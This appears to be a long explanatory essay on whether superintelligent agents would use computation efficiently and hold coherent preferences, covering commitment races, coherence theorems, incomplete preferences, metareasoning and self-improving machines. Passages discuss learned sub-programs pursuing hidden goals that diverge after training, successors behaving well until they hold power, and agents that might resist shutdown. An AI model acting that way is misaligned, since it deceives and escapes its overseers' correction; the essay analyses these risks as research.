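An agent may also create such parts by accident. It often finds solutions by searching through a huge number of programs and keeping the one that scores best. If the problem is hard enough, that program may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. Pursuing that goal has to produce good scores during the search, but it can have different results afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

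Testing offers limited protection. Suppose a program should print 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and the agent can't understand the code and can only watch the output. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0, so to be certain, the agent would have to watch for longer than the longest such delay. That delay is finite for programs of a given length, but it grows with length faster than any computable function. This is a worst case, and an agent that could read the code might quickly work out whether it ever prints a 0. A superintelligence might read code very well, but the programs it needed to check might also be more complicated.

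### When thinking more does harm

The problems so far arise because the agent can't think enough. But when other agents respond to it, thinking can leave it worse off even if the thinking uses no resources.

In 1967 Good, who proposed type II rationality, proved that free information can't lower the expected utility of a rational agent deciding alone, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tuisov's proof about computations relies on the same reason. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions. The agent's choice must not affect the facts it is unsure about, it must follow through on its own plans, and its probabilities must meet some technical requirements. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1984 that the guarantee does not hold in games where the first condition fails.

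The game of Chicken is an example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs to either driver are:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | 2 |
| Go straight | 8 | −6 |

If neither driver can see what the other is doing, the only stable strategy they can both use is to go straight a fifth of the time. Swerving then earns an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, the same as going straight (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 6), so neither driver gains by changing.

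Now suppose the second driver can see the first clearly, and the first driver knows this. She throws her steering wheel out of the window, so he can only swerve and get 2 or crash and get −6. He swerves. He has more information than before, yet he gets 2 instead of 5.2. Ignoring what he sees would only cause a crash. He does worse because the first driver knew he would see what she did and respond to it.

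This can also happen in games other than Chicken. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that, in general, a game can be changed slightly so that extra information harms a player, unless the rules restrict which changes are possible.

An agent that can work out what others will do doesn't need to observe them, since thinking about them has the same effect. So a computation may have negative value even before subtracting the time and resources it uses. An efficient agent would try to avoid such computations, but to recognise them it would have to think about the other agents, and that thinking may itself harm it.

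### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could push capable agents to commit too early. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. "Before" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order.

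With the payoffs in the table, two sensible drivers could still crash. Suppose each can commit to going straight, and a driver who hasn't committed will see the other's commitment in time to swerve. If neither commits, they play as before and average 5.2 each. Let r be the chance that the other driver has already committed. Then committing is worth 8(1 − r) − 6r, and waiting is worth 5.2(1 − r) + 2r. Committing is better whenever r is below about 26%. If each driver puts r at 20%, both commit and get −6. Checking for the other's commitment first would prevent the crash, but a driver who is sure to check first gives the other a reason to commit.

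Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. They use different standard formulas for a fair division, and each regards asking for more than its formula allows as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. He answers the objection that intelligent systems would see this coming by arguing that they are under pressure to commit early, when they know least. Humans seldom get into such fights, but an AI could make a binding commitment simply by altering its code. He isn't certain that this is a big problem.

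In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents that reward commitments. In his example, he and another person must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. He thinks $5 each is fair, so if the other person commits to demanding $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is no better than asking for the fair split. Committing earlier doesn't help either, because his response doesn't depend on who went first.

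This policy deters anyone who can predict it and cares about money. But against someone who has already committed to $6, it gives Yudkowsky about $3.33 on average, while agreeing for certain would give him $4. The two also need similar ideas of what is fair. If the other person sincerely believes that $6 is the fair share, they will fail to agree about one time in six, though that is still a much smaller loss than a war. Kokotajlo answered that agents worth calling rational would probably manage something like this, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build will. Another participant, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning from one game to a general theory.

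The dispute continued in a discussion of "updateless" agents, which follow whatever policy looked best before they learned anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses only 25 cents each game, so an updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden.

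Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that updatelessness would prevent commitment races. Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything without harm by responding as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but said that each must still decide in advance which information may influence its actions. Letting an action depend on another agent's behaviour helps in some situations and invites exploitation in others. Which matters more depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may choose policies that conflict.

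Soto also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would find a way round the problem just because it is so capable. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a player improves, but beating a copy of oneself doesn't, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining between superintelligences is more like playing against a copy. Greater intelligence would help them find reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share. He allows that the first effect might outgrow the second, but says this needs its own argument.

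*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He now hopes only that his method would stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

### Whether real minds resemble the ideal

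These problems concern what an ideal reasoner inside the world would do, but a separate doubt is whether any theory of ideal reasoning describes real minds well. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the debate, traces the term "realism about rationality" to a September 2018 essay by AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo contrasts momentum in physics, which a short equation defines, with fitness in biology. Fitness is just as useful an idea, but calculating an organism's fitness requires describing its body, genes and environment in great detail. Realists about rationality think that intelligence is more like momentum.

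Ngo doubted this because the known examples of intelligence, in humans, animals and neural networks, are messy. He thought that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork of modules, and that describing it as having "beliefs" might leave out a lot. If so, studying the limit of unlimited intelligence would reveal little about the systems people build. He wrote the essay more to explain his view than to defend it, and now holds a view close to the realism he described. The argument doesn't depend on his still believing it, but it is more a reason for caution than a proof.

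It also doesn't count directly against bounded optimality. The best program for a given machine might be a patchwork that no short theory could describe. If so, a superintelligence could use its computation superbly, and people who expected it to resemble a textbook agent could still misjudge how it would approach problems.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raised a related objection in 2026 to the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power. He thinks the argument rests on a hidden assumption that a model pursues a single, narrow goal and chooses everything it does for its consequences. Anthropic's researchers, he wrote, have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex". He still thinks power-seeking is a real risk, but expects it to arise in less tidy ways.

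In an online discussion of these remarks, one reader defended Amodei with the example of an AI that writes software. Training may have shaped it to do the things that produce good code. It could understand an argument that taking over the world would make finished software more likely and still not act on it, just as people often hear clever arguments without being moved by them. A critic answered that present models are not very powerful, so their habits are weak evidence of how powerful systems would behave. The critic added that systems that choose actions by their consequences win in open competition, so even if one developer builds a powerful system without this trait, another can build a stronger one that has it.

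Both could be right, since the defence is about the systems that current training produces and the criticism is about what competition eventually favours. Amodei's evidence bears mainly on whether a system's decisions serve one goal, and much less on whether it wastes computation. The software-writing AI could ration its thinking very well while having no goals beyond the code it is working on. Measuring whether models become more consistent as they improve would test the claim about single goals more directly than either argument does.

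### Problems for the theory and problems for the agent

People who expect capable agents to become efficient can accept all the mathematics and reply that it exposes gaps in human theories that may never affect a capable agent. Demski and Garrabrant say much the same about their own work. They don't expect future AI systems to fail from being bad at imagining alternative actions. They worry that developers with confused ideas about agency won't understand what they are building. They point out that people easily choose $10 over $5 and that evolution produced human brains without a theory of agency.

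The reply works well for the five-and-ten problem. The agent that takes the $5 trusts one kind of proof completely and never tries anything else. Training that rewarded money would soon remove that habit, and an agent that noticed others getting $10 would have reason to question its proof.

Bounded optimality also answers much of the worry about logical uncertainty. Mathematicians make good guesses about unproven statements without a complete theory of how to do so. An agent can be boundedly optimal and still leave a consequence unexplored if exploring it wouldn't be worth the computation, though it may lose to a rival that happened to explore it.

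The problems posed by successors and parts are harder to dismiss in this way, because skill that comes from experience depends on seeing mistakes. An agent can learn to delegate small jobs by watching some of them go wrong, but it can't learn that way from a successor that behaves perfectly until the successor holds all the power. A cautious agent could limit the danger by building only helpers it can check, but it would give up some of what stronger helpers could have done.

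The reply is weakest where rivals are involved. A superintelligence with no equals could probably outthink anyone who tried to commit against it. But when equal rivals become more capable together, both can still lose even if neither reasons badly. The two drivers who each thought there was a 20% chance of an earlier commitment both made the best choice given their beliefs, and both got −6. If both had swerved, each would have got 6.

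## Whether avoiding waste requires consistent preferences

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect an agent that stops wasting resources to end up with coherent preferences, meaning that it chooses as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. If they are right, we could infer that a superintelligence that avoids waste also weighs everything it cares about on a single scale. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether avoiding waste leads to coherent preferences.

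### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent makes willingly, one at a time, and that is certain to leave it worse off. The three taxi rides that end back in Berkeley are one example. Bales describes another, in which an agent seems to prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has its apple back but has lost three pennies. Its strategy was dominated, because refusing every trade would have left it with the same apple and all its money. No utility function over the three foods fits these choices, because it would have to give the banana a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot, which is impossible.

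### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

An agent can avoid cycles like this and still not maximise expected utility. Its preferences fit the expected utility formula if and only if they meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Completeness requires that, given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R. The two conditions about gambles are continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks a prospect between two others, it is indifferent between that prospect and some gamble on the other two. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, doesn't reverse the agent's preference between them.

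The proof builds the utility function from the agent's choices. Suppose the best thing an agent could get is a house and the worst is nothing. The proof assigns the house a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. To find the utility of a car, it uses the gamble between the house and nothing that the agent likes exactly as much as the car. If that gamble has a 30% chance of the house, the car's utility is 0.3. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists, and completeness guarantees that the agent can compare it with the car.

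Now the agent faces an equal chance of getting the house or the car. Independence means it can replace the car with the matching gamble, a 0.3 chance of the house, so its total chance of getting the house is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. This is also the expected utility of the house-or-car gamble. The agent can convert every prospect into a chance of the house this way, and it prefers the prospect with the highest chance.

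The theorem doesn't address losing money, so concluding that a thrifty agent maximises expected utility requires a separate argument that breaking each condition leads to a loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made a careful attempt in a 2022 book, but Bales finds that nobody has such an argument for continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also a penny to avoid a 1% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. These payments may seem excessive, but each one lowers the agent's risk, so the agent never suffers a certain loss.

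### Whether every agent is coherent

Bales also shows that the agent with the fruit and the carrot could be maximising expected utility. Perhaps it wants a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and these changes are worth three pennies to it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the general point in 2018 that if a utility function can rank whole histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For instance, a robot that only twitches at random maximises the function that gives 1 to the history containing exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. An observer therefore can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour just from knowing that it maximises some function of this kind.

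Ngo has argued that coherence is not well defined for behaviour in the real world. The theorem is about preferences between fixed prospects, but a real agent never faces exactly the same situation twice. If it chooses a banana today and an apple tomorrow, an observer has to decide whether it faced the same choice both times, and the theorem provides no criterion for deciding this.

The usual reply is that nobody will pay for a robot that only twitches. Companies want systems that earn money, write software or cure diseases, so economic pressure favours agents whose utility functions concern resources and outcomes. Losing three pennies makes such an agent worse off, so the money pump argument applies again.

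This reply assumes something about what the agent wants, but the money pump argument was supposed to work without such an assumption. Competition also allows a wider range of goals than the reply suggests. A trading program might care about profit and also refuse to lie to clients. It might even aim only to trade as the best profit-seeking trader would, and could then earn just as much without wanting money.

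Successful organisations do not always have consistent preferences about outcomes either. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking can be consistent, but the board's preferences are circular. Many companies still decide this way, presumably because rivals seldom manage to exploit this or because voting has other benefits.

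### Options that an agent can't compare

The most influential objection to the argument concerns completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley concludes that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite supports their claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results, about bets that are certain to lose, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

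Shah replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and never loses money overall on a round trip. If it would pay to go from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would have to be paid to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Giving the agent a price for every move also assumes completeness. Shah agreed that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense, though he found that sense odd, since people who describe a theorem in English rarely list every assumption. In the end, they disagreed mainly about how misleading earlier writers had been.

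Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it has an extra dollar in it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) notes that such cases are common in ordinary life, and argues that decision theory should offer guidance to people who face them.

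A gap seems to expose the agent to a new kind of money pump. Suppose the agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them.

1. The agent starts with A, and someone offers B in exchange. It has no preference, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers A-minus in exchange for B. It has no preference here either, so it may accept again.

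If it accepts both trades, it has lost a dollar for nothing. But unlike the agent with the fruit, it didn't have to accept them. Refusing either one would have been just as consistent with its preferences and would have prevented the loss.

Thornley proposes a rule that blocks the money pump, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent can't take A-minus, so it keeps the album. He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices.

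To see why, suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because it is worse than A, and the agent likes C even less than B. Then C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both were worse than A, and would have kept A. So an agent that looks ahead never faces a choice where the rule and its preferences conflict.

### The demand for a concrete case

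Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and asked for an example of something such an agent would actually do that was "incoherent yet not dominated". Without one, he thought, the objection was like pointing out that a rock has no coherent preferences and yet never loses anything it values, which is true only because a rock wants nothing.

The agent with the album and the egg may be able to avoid waste without consistent preferences. In one possible situation, it has A and trades it for B. In an alternative situation, it has B and trades it for A-minus. Neither trade leaves it with something it likes less than what it had. Yet no utility function over the three options fits both trades. B would have to be worth at least as much as A, and A-minus at least as much as B, so A-minus would have to be worth at least as much as A, although the agent prefers A.

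Whether these choices are free of waste depends on how the agent regards them beforehand. Suppose a coin toss will decide which situation it faces. Planning to accept in both gives it an equal chance of B or A-minus, while planning to refuse in both gives it an equal chance of A or B. The second plan looks like the first with a dollar added half the time. But however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two plans' outcomes.

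Philosophers call cases like this "opaque sweetening", and two plausible principles conflict in them. One permits the agent to accept in both situations, because that plan is guaranteed not to give it anything it likes less than what the other plan would give. The other, stochastic dominance, requires it to prefer the gamble with the better overall chances. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend stochastic dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

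Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* supports the same answer mathematically. Dropping completeness from a standard set of conditions leaves an agent with a set of expected-utility scales instead of one. Such an agent prefers one gamble to another when every scale ranks it higher. Some scales may put the album far above the egg and others far below, but every scale ranks the plan to refuse above the plan to accept by half the value of the dollar.

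So Yudkowsky's demand can be met for two situations that the agent considers separately, but it is much less clear that it can be met for an agent that plans for both at once. The more situations an agent plans for together, the more its choices have to fit with each other.

*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, an essay written partly in answer to Yudkowsky, describes a scientist who searches for alien life without knowing whether the search will lead to an invasion, a peaceful meeting or just a Nobel Prize. The scientist would rank these outcomes very differently, so the essay concludes that the search itself has no single place in the ranking. It adds that a superintelligence would also have to make discoveries by pursuing things whose value it can't yet know.

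The case doesn't show what it is meant to, because expected utility was designed to give a single value to a gamble with very different possible results, such as a lottery ticket. If the scientist enjoys searching for its own sake, as the essay suggests, then a utility function that values searching fits the choice. A footnote in the essay acknowledges a similar objection. The example is stronger if the scientist can't assign any probabilities to the results. But then the scientist has a gap in their preferences, much like the person choosing between the egg and the album, and open-ended discovery adds nothing new.

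### Whether agents would fill the gaps

Thornley's interest in gaps in preferences is partly practical. He has proposed building AI systems with no preference about when people shut them down, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The proposal would fail if capable agents got rid of their gaps.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that they would. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can veto any trade. Their example is two people sharing a pizza, who value the toppings like this:

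| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The pair then behaves like one agent that ranks the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

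Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom and get an offer of anchovy, or to start with anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni. There are four possible plans:

| Plan | Average for David | Average for John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept anchovy only | 3 | 1 |
| Accept pepperoni only | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both offers | 2.5 | 2 |

John and David each do better by accepting both offers than by refusing both, so their vetoes are wasteful. If they were three times as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, the full contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, and he wouldn't sign it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If David gives up his veto with probability one in three, the chance of ending up with anchovy is the same as if both offers were refused, but pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely. David's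 average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

They argue that a gain like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If so, preferences with such gaps are unstable, because the agent always has a reason to fill them in. They acknowledge that the argument needs more work. For example, the members might disagree about which offers are likely, or the value of a pizza might change as the chances to trade it run out. Contracts also take effort to make, and economists have shown that even rational bargainers sometimes miss gains from trade when each has private information.

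Thornley mainly objects that the waste comes from the veto rule, which compares each offer only with the pizza the pair has now. An agent that looked ahead could see that refusing both offers was a poor plan and choose another, without signing anything.

Petersen developed this idea mathematically in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). At each step, Petersen's agent sets aside the plans still open to it that its preferences rule out. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that was worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds when chance affects outcomes, and whether the agent works backwards from its predicted later choices or sticks to its first plan. It also holds if the agent makes a fresh plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent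 intends to do afterwards.

The rule leaves the agent free to choose any of the last three plans in the table. Once it has chosen, though, it acts as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. An onlooker who sees the mule walking towards the hay can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't mean the mule preferred hay all along.

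Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the start. When it comes to shutting down an AI system, he cares about what the system does after it has chosen. It might pick arbitrarily between a plan in which people press the off button and one in which they don't, then prevent anyone from changing the result. Petersen's theorem refutes the claim that gaps must lead to waste, but it doesn't remove Wentworth's worry, because an agent can avoid waste by behaving like an agent with no gaps from its first decision on.

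Agents can't plan for options that have never occurred to them, and Petersen's results for this case are more encouraging for Thornley. If new options keep appearing, the agent may have to settle some comparisons it had left open, since it should not take something worse than an option it passed up before. But if its options fall into groups, such as eggs and albums, and it can compare them only within a group, the agent always remains free to choose at least one option from each group, however many decisions it faces.

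### Consistency without a single goal

A more modest claim is that agents with preferences tend to stop making choices that visibly lose them something, without acquiring one fixed goal. According to AI Impacts' *Agency*, Katja Grace concludes that there is "probably a pressure to become more coherent, if you have preferences".

The pressure to avoid waste doesn't determine what the agent ends up wanting. Suppose an agent is willing to buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1. It would lose a dollar by making both trades. It could fix this by valuing apples at $1, $2 or anything in between, and the loss doesn't show which price is right.

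An agent can also see removing its own circular preferences as a loss. Bales considers an AI system with circular preferences that builds a successor. To avoid passing on the circularity, the system has to leave out one of its own preferences. If it leaves out the preference for an apple over a carrot and gives the successor the opposite one, the successor will pay pennies to swap apples for carrots, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse. Some circular preferences may therefore survive because the agent favours every trade they lead it to make. Bales adds that an agent might protect itself better by putting its effort into understanding the stock market than into removing a circular preference. He expects optimisation to push advanced AI systems towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they often meet, but not all the way.

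*Contra "Strong Coherence"* questions whether minds of this kind have a final goal at all. The essay defines strong coherence as choosing actions to maximise the expected value of a single, fixed utility function over states of the world. It argues that people and animals don't work like this, and that AI systems produced by training probably won't either. It draws on shard theory, proposed by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, which treats a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts and that rewards make stronger or weaker. A person might have one such influence concerning dogs and another concerning diamonds. Thinking in terms of utility can help them avoid plans that waste money they could have spent on either, but it doesn't give them a single formula for valuing dogs and diamonds in every context.

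The essay is, by its own description, low-confidence speculation, and its evidence from animals may not carry over to a system that can redesign itself. A commenter describes a middle position in which an agent's values could gradually stop interfering with each other, and the agent could resolve any conflicts it noticed among things it cared about. It still wouldn't want to become a maximiser of one function, because that would mean giving up some of what it values now. Another commenter replied that such an agent might leave itself alone and build a separate system that maximises a single function, as some people are now trying to do. So even if the modest thesis is true of an agent, it may not be true of everything the agent builds.

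### What thrift implies about goals

Avoiding waste gives an agent the strongest reason to make consistent choices when it can foresee its trades, cares about what it would lose and can change its behaviour. The more of its future such an agent plans at once, the more it will look as if it has a single utility function. But planning for every possible situation takes more computation than any real agent has. An agent that plans for one part of its life at a time can use different exchange rates in different parts, and may never face the pair of trades that would reveal the difference.

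Filling gaps in preferences also takes resources. To value the album relative to everything else it might trade, an agent has to deliberate or pick a number arbitrarily and remember it. To follow Thornley's rule, it has to remember what it has turned down. An agent that expects only a few trades might do better with the rule, while one that expects millions might do better with a full list of values. An agent trying to avoid waste would choose whichever method used fewer resources, which could lead one agent to complete its preferences and another to leave them incomplete.

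Gaps in an agent's preferences also make it less clear how long it should think. Suppose an agent scores its options on two scales and prefers one option to another only when it scores higher on both. Doing a calculation would improve its decision by 3 points on the first scale and not at all on the second, but it would also lose 1 point on each scale by calculating. The net effect is a gain of 2 on the first scale and a loss of 1 on the second, so the agent has no preference between calculating and acting immediately. Either choice would seem wasteful to an observer who used only the scale on which that choice scores lower.

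So people who know only that an agent avoids waste can expect it not to pay for a series of trades that it can see will leave it where it started, unless it values the trades themselves. They can't tell whether it wants eggs, albums or to keep its promises, or whether all its choices serve one purpose. Even if it settles on a single price for the album, another copy with the same gaps in its preferences could settle on a different price, and neither would waste anything.

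## Whether the best use of computation can itself be computed

An agent that wants to avoid wasting thought has to decide how long to think about each problem. That decision takes thought too, so the agent could also think about how long to spend on it, and so on without end. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes this infinite regress as a series of "ever-costlier reasoning problems". If agents have no good way out of the regress, even a superintelligence can't be relied on to think for the right length of time.

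### Thinking about how to think

Suppose an agent has 10 minutes to work on a problem. If it starts immediately, it gains 1 point per minute, or 10 points in all. It could instead spend the first m minutes on metareasoning, working out how to approach the problem. Each minute of this adds 0.3 points to what it gains in every later minute, so its total is

(1 + 0.3m) × (10 − m).

Three minutes of metareasoning give 13.3 points and five give 12.5. The best choice is 3 minutes 20 seconds, which gives 13.33. But if each minute of metareasoning adds only 0.1 points to each remaining minute, instead of 0.3, the total is 10 − 0.1m², and any metareasoning leaves the agent worse off. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), which models this kind of choice mathematically, also notes that little or no metareasoning is sometimes best. To choose well, the agent needs to know whether the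 figure is 0.3 or 0.1, and finding out uses some of its 10 minutes.

Russell and Subramanian say that the metalevel problem, choosing which computations to run, is often harder than the original problem. For example, a chess program that examines one position at a time, with 30 to choose from at each step and time for 10 steps, could follow any of about 590 trillion sequences. A perfect metareasoner would follow one that leads to the best move, but the program usually can't tell which sequences do without running them.

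Metareasoning can be impractical even when it seems manageable in theory. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* studies agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when their actions have uncertain results. It proves that the time needed for perfect metareasoning is at most a polynomial (such as the square or the cube) of the time the planner takes. Theorists usually consider that manageable. But if the planner takes 1,000 steps and the polynomial is the square, metareasoning could take a million steps, and an agent with time for that many could have finished planning long before.

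### Leaving the problem to the designer

Bounded optimality, the standard of running the best program for a given machine, avoids the regress because it applies to whole programs. Any time a program spends on metareasoning already counts against its results. The best program might use a crude rule for when to stop computing, and it doesn't have to verify that the rule is good.

Someone still has to find that program. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter is a much easier case. The designer has 40 neural networks, which take different lengths of time to read an address, and must decide which of them to run and in what order. Even if the networks must run in order of increasing accuracy, there are about a trillion possible sequences. But Russell and Subramanian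 give a method that builds the best sequence out of shorter ones. If the networks take 1 to 40 seconds to run, the method needs on the order of 1.3 million steps, and the designer has to use it only once for all the letters the machine will sort. In the paper's simulations, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived at the ideal rate.

A self-improving agent does the designer's job, so it has to decide how much time to spend looking for a better program. The regress returns, but in a milder form because one improvement can help with many later decisions. Learning makes the agent's task harder. Russell and Subramanian point out that if a learning agent's program is too small, there may be no single best design for it to settle on. The agent will then have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

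### As good as any program, on a faster machine

Computer scientists who compare algorithms usually ignore constant factors, such as one program always taking twice as long as another. Russell and Subramanian use the same idea to define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E), for every program l′ and every n above n₀.

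Here kM is machine M made k times faster, and V* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity n. So the program does at least as well on the faster machine as any program does on the original one, except perhaps in simple environments.

A program can meet this standard without knowing how much time it will have. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. If a problem needs 9 seconds of work, the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are too short, but the 16-second run is long enough. The five runs take 31 seconds in total, or 7.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. A speedup of four is always enough, because the last run is less than twice as long as necessary and the earlier runs together are shorter than the last.

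A program can meet this weaker standard and still lose more than a third of what its own machine could achieve. Russell and Subramanian describe three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The doubling program runs nothing in the 1-second round, the 2-second procedure in the next two rounds and the 7-second procedure in the 8-second round. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the best program for the original machine averages a quality of 0.25. On a machine four times as fast, the doubling program has its 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds and averages about 0.55. On the original machine it averages only 0.16, because it can't finish the 7-second procedure within 10 seconds.

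The method also requires the designer to supply a good program for each deadline. To stop at the right time, the doubling program needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target quality that someone has calculated in advance.

### A fastest algorithm with an enormous constant

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removes the need for anyone to supply good programs. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of a problem and runs three processes at once:

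1. With 10% of its time, it goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit.
2. With another 10%, it calculates these limits for the input it has to deal with, and notes which program has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one of these runs produces the answer.

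Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable time limit of t(x) on input x. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes no longer than

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The 5 comes from the doubling, which can multiply the time by 4, and from giving the runs only 80% of the machine (4 ÷ 0.8 = 5).

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps by the usual method. Faster methods exist, and there may be one that nobody has discovered. If that method has the required proofs, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables.

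The difficulty lies in "large enough", because the constant c more than doubles with each extra bit in the proof. Even for a 1,000-bit proof, which is about two lines of text, Hutter's formula gives a constant of more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. He points out that a version of the algorithm that remembers its progress would go through the proofs only once, but no physical computer could finish even one pass. He suggests that cleverer ways of finding proofs could reduce the constant.

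His theorem also doesn't help with poorly specified problems. For example, a superintelligence that wanted to persuade a government of something would have no formal definition of a correct answer.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

Hutter's algorithm can't improve the way it searches for proofs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, initial code, environment and goal. The axioms also account for the resources that computation uses. The machine rewrites its code only when it finds a proof that rewriting it now would be better than leaving it as it is.

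The machine compares each rewrite with leaving its code as it is, which includes continuing to search, so it doesn't always accept the first improvement it finds. Suppose it would earn 100 if it never changed and 105 if it made a certain rewrite now, but 110 on average if it kept searching for a better one. It can't prove that making the rewrite now is better than waiting, so it waits. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one possible, given its resources and its initial method of search.

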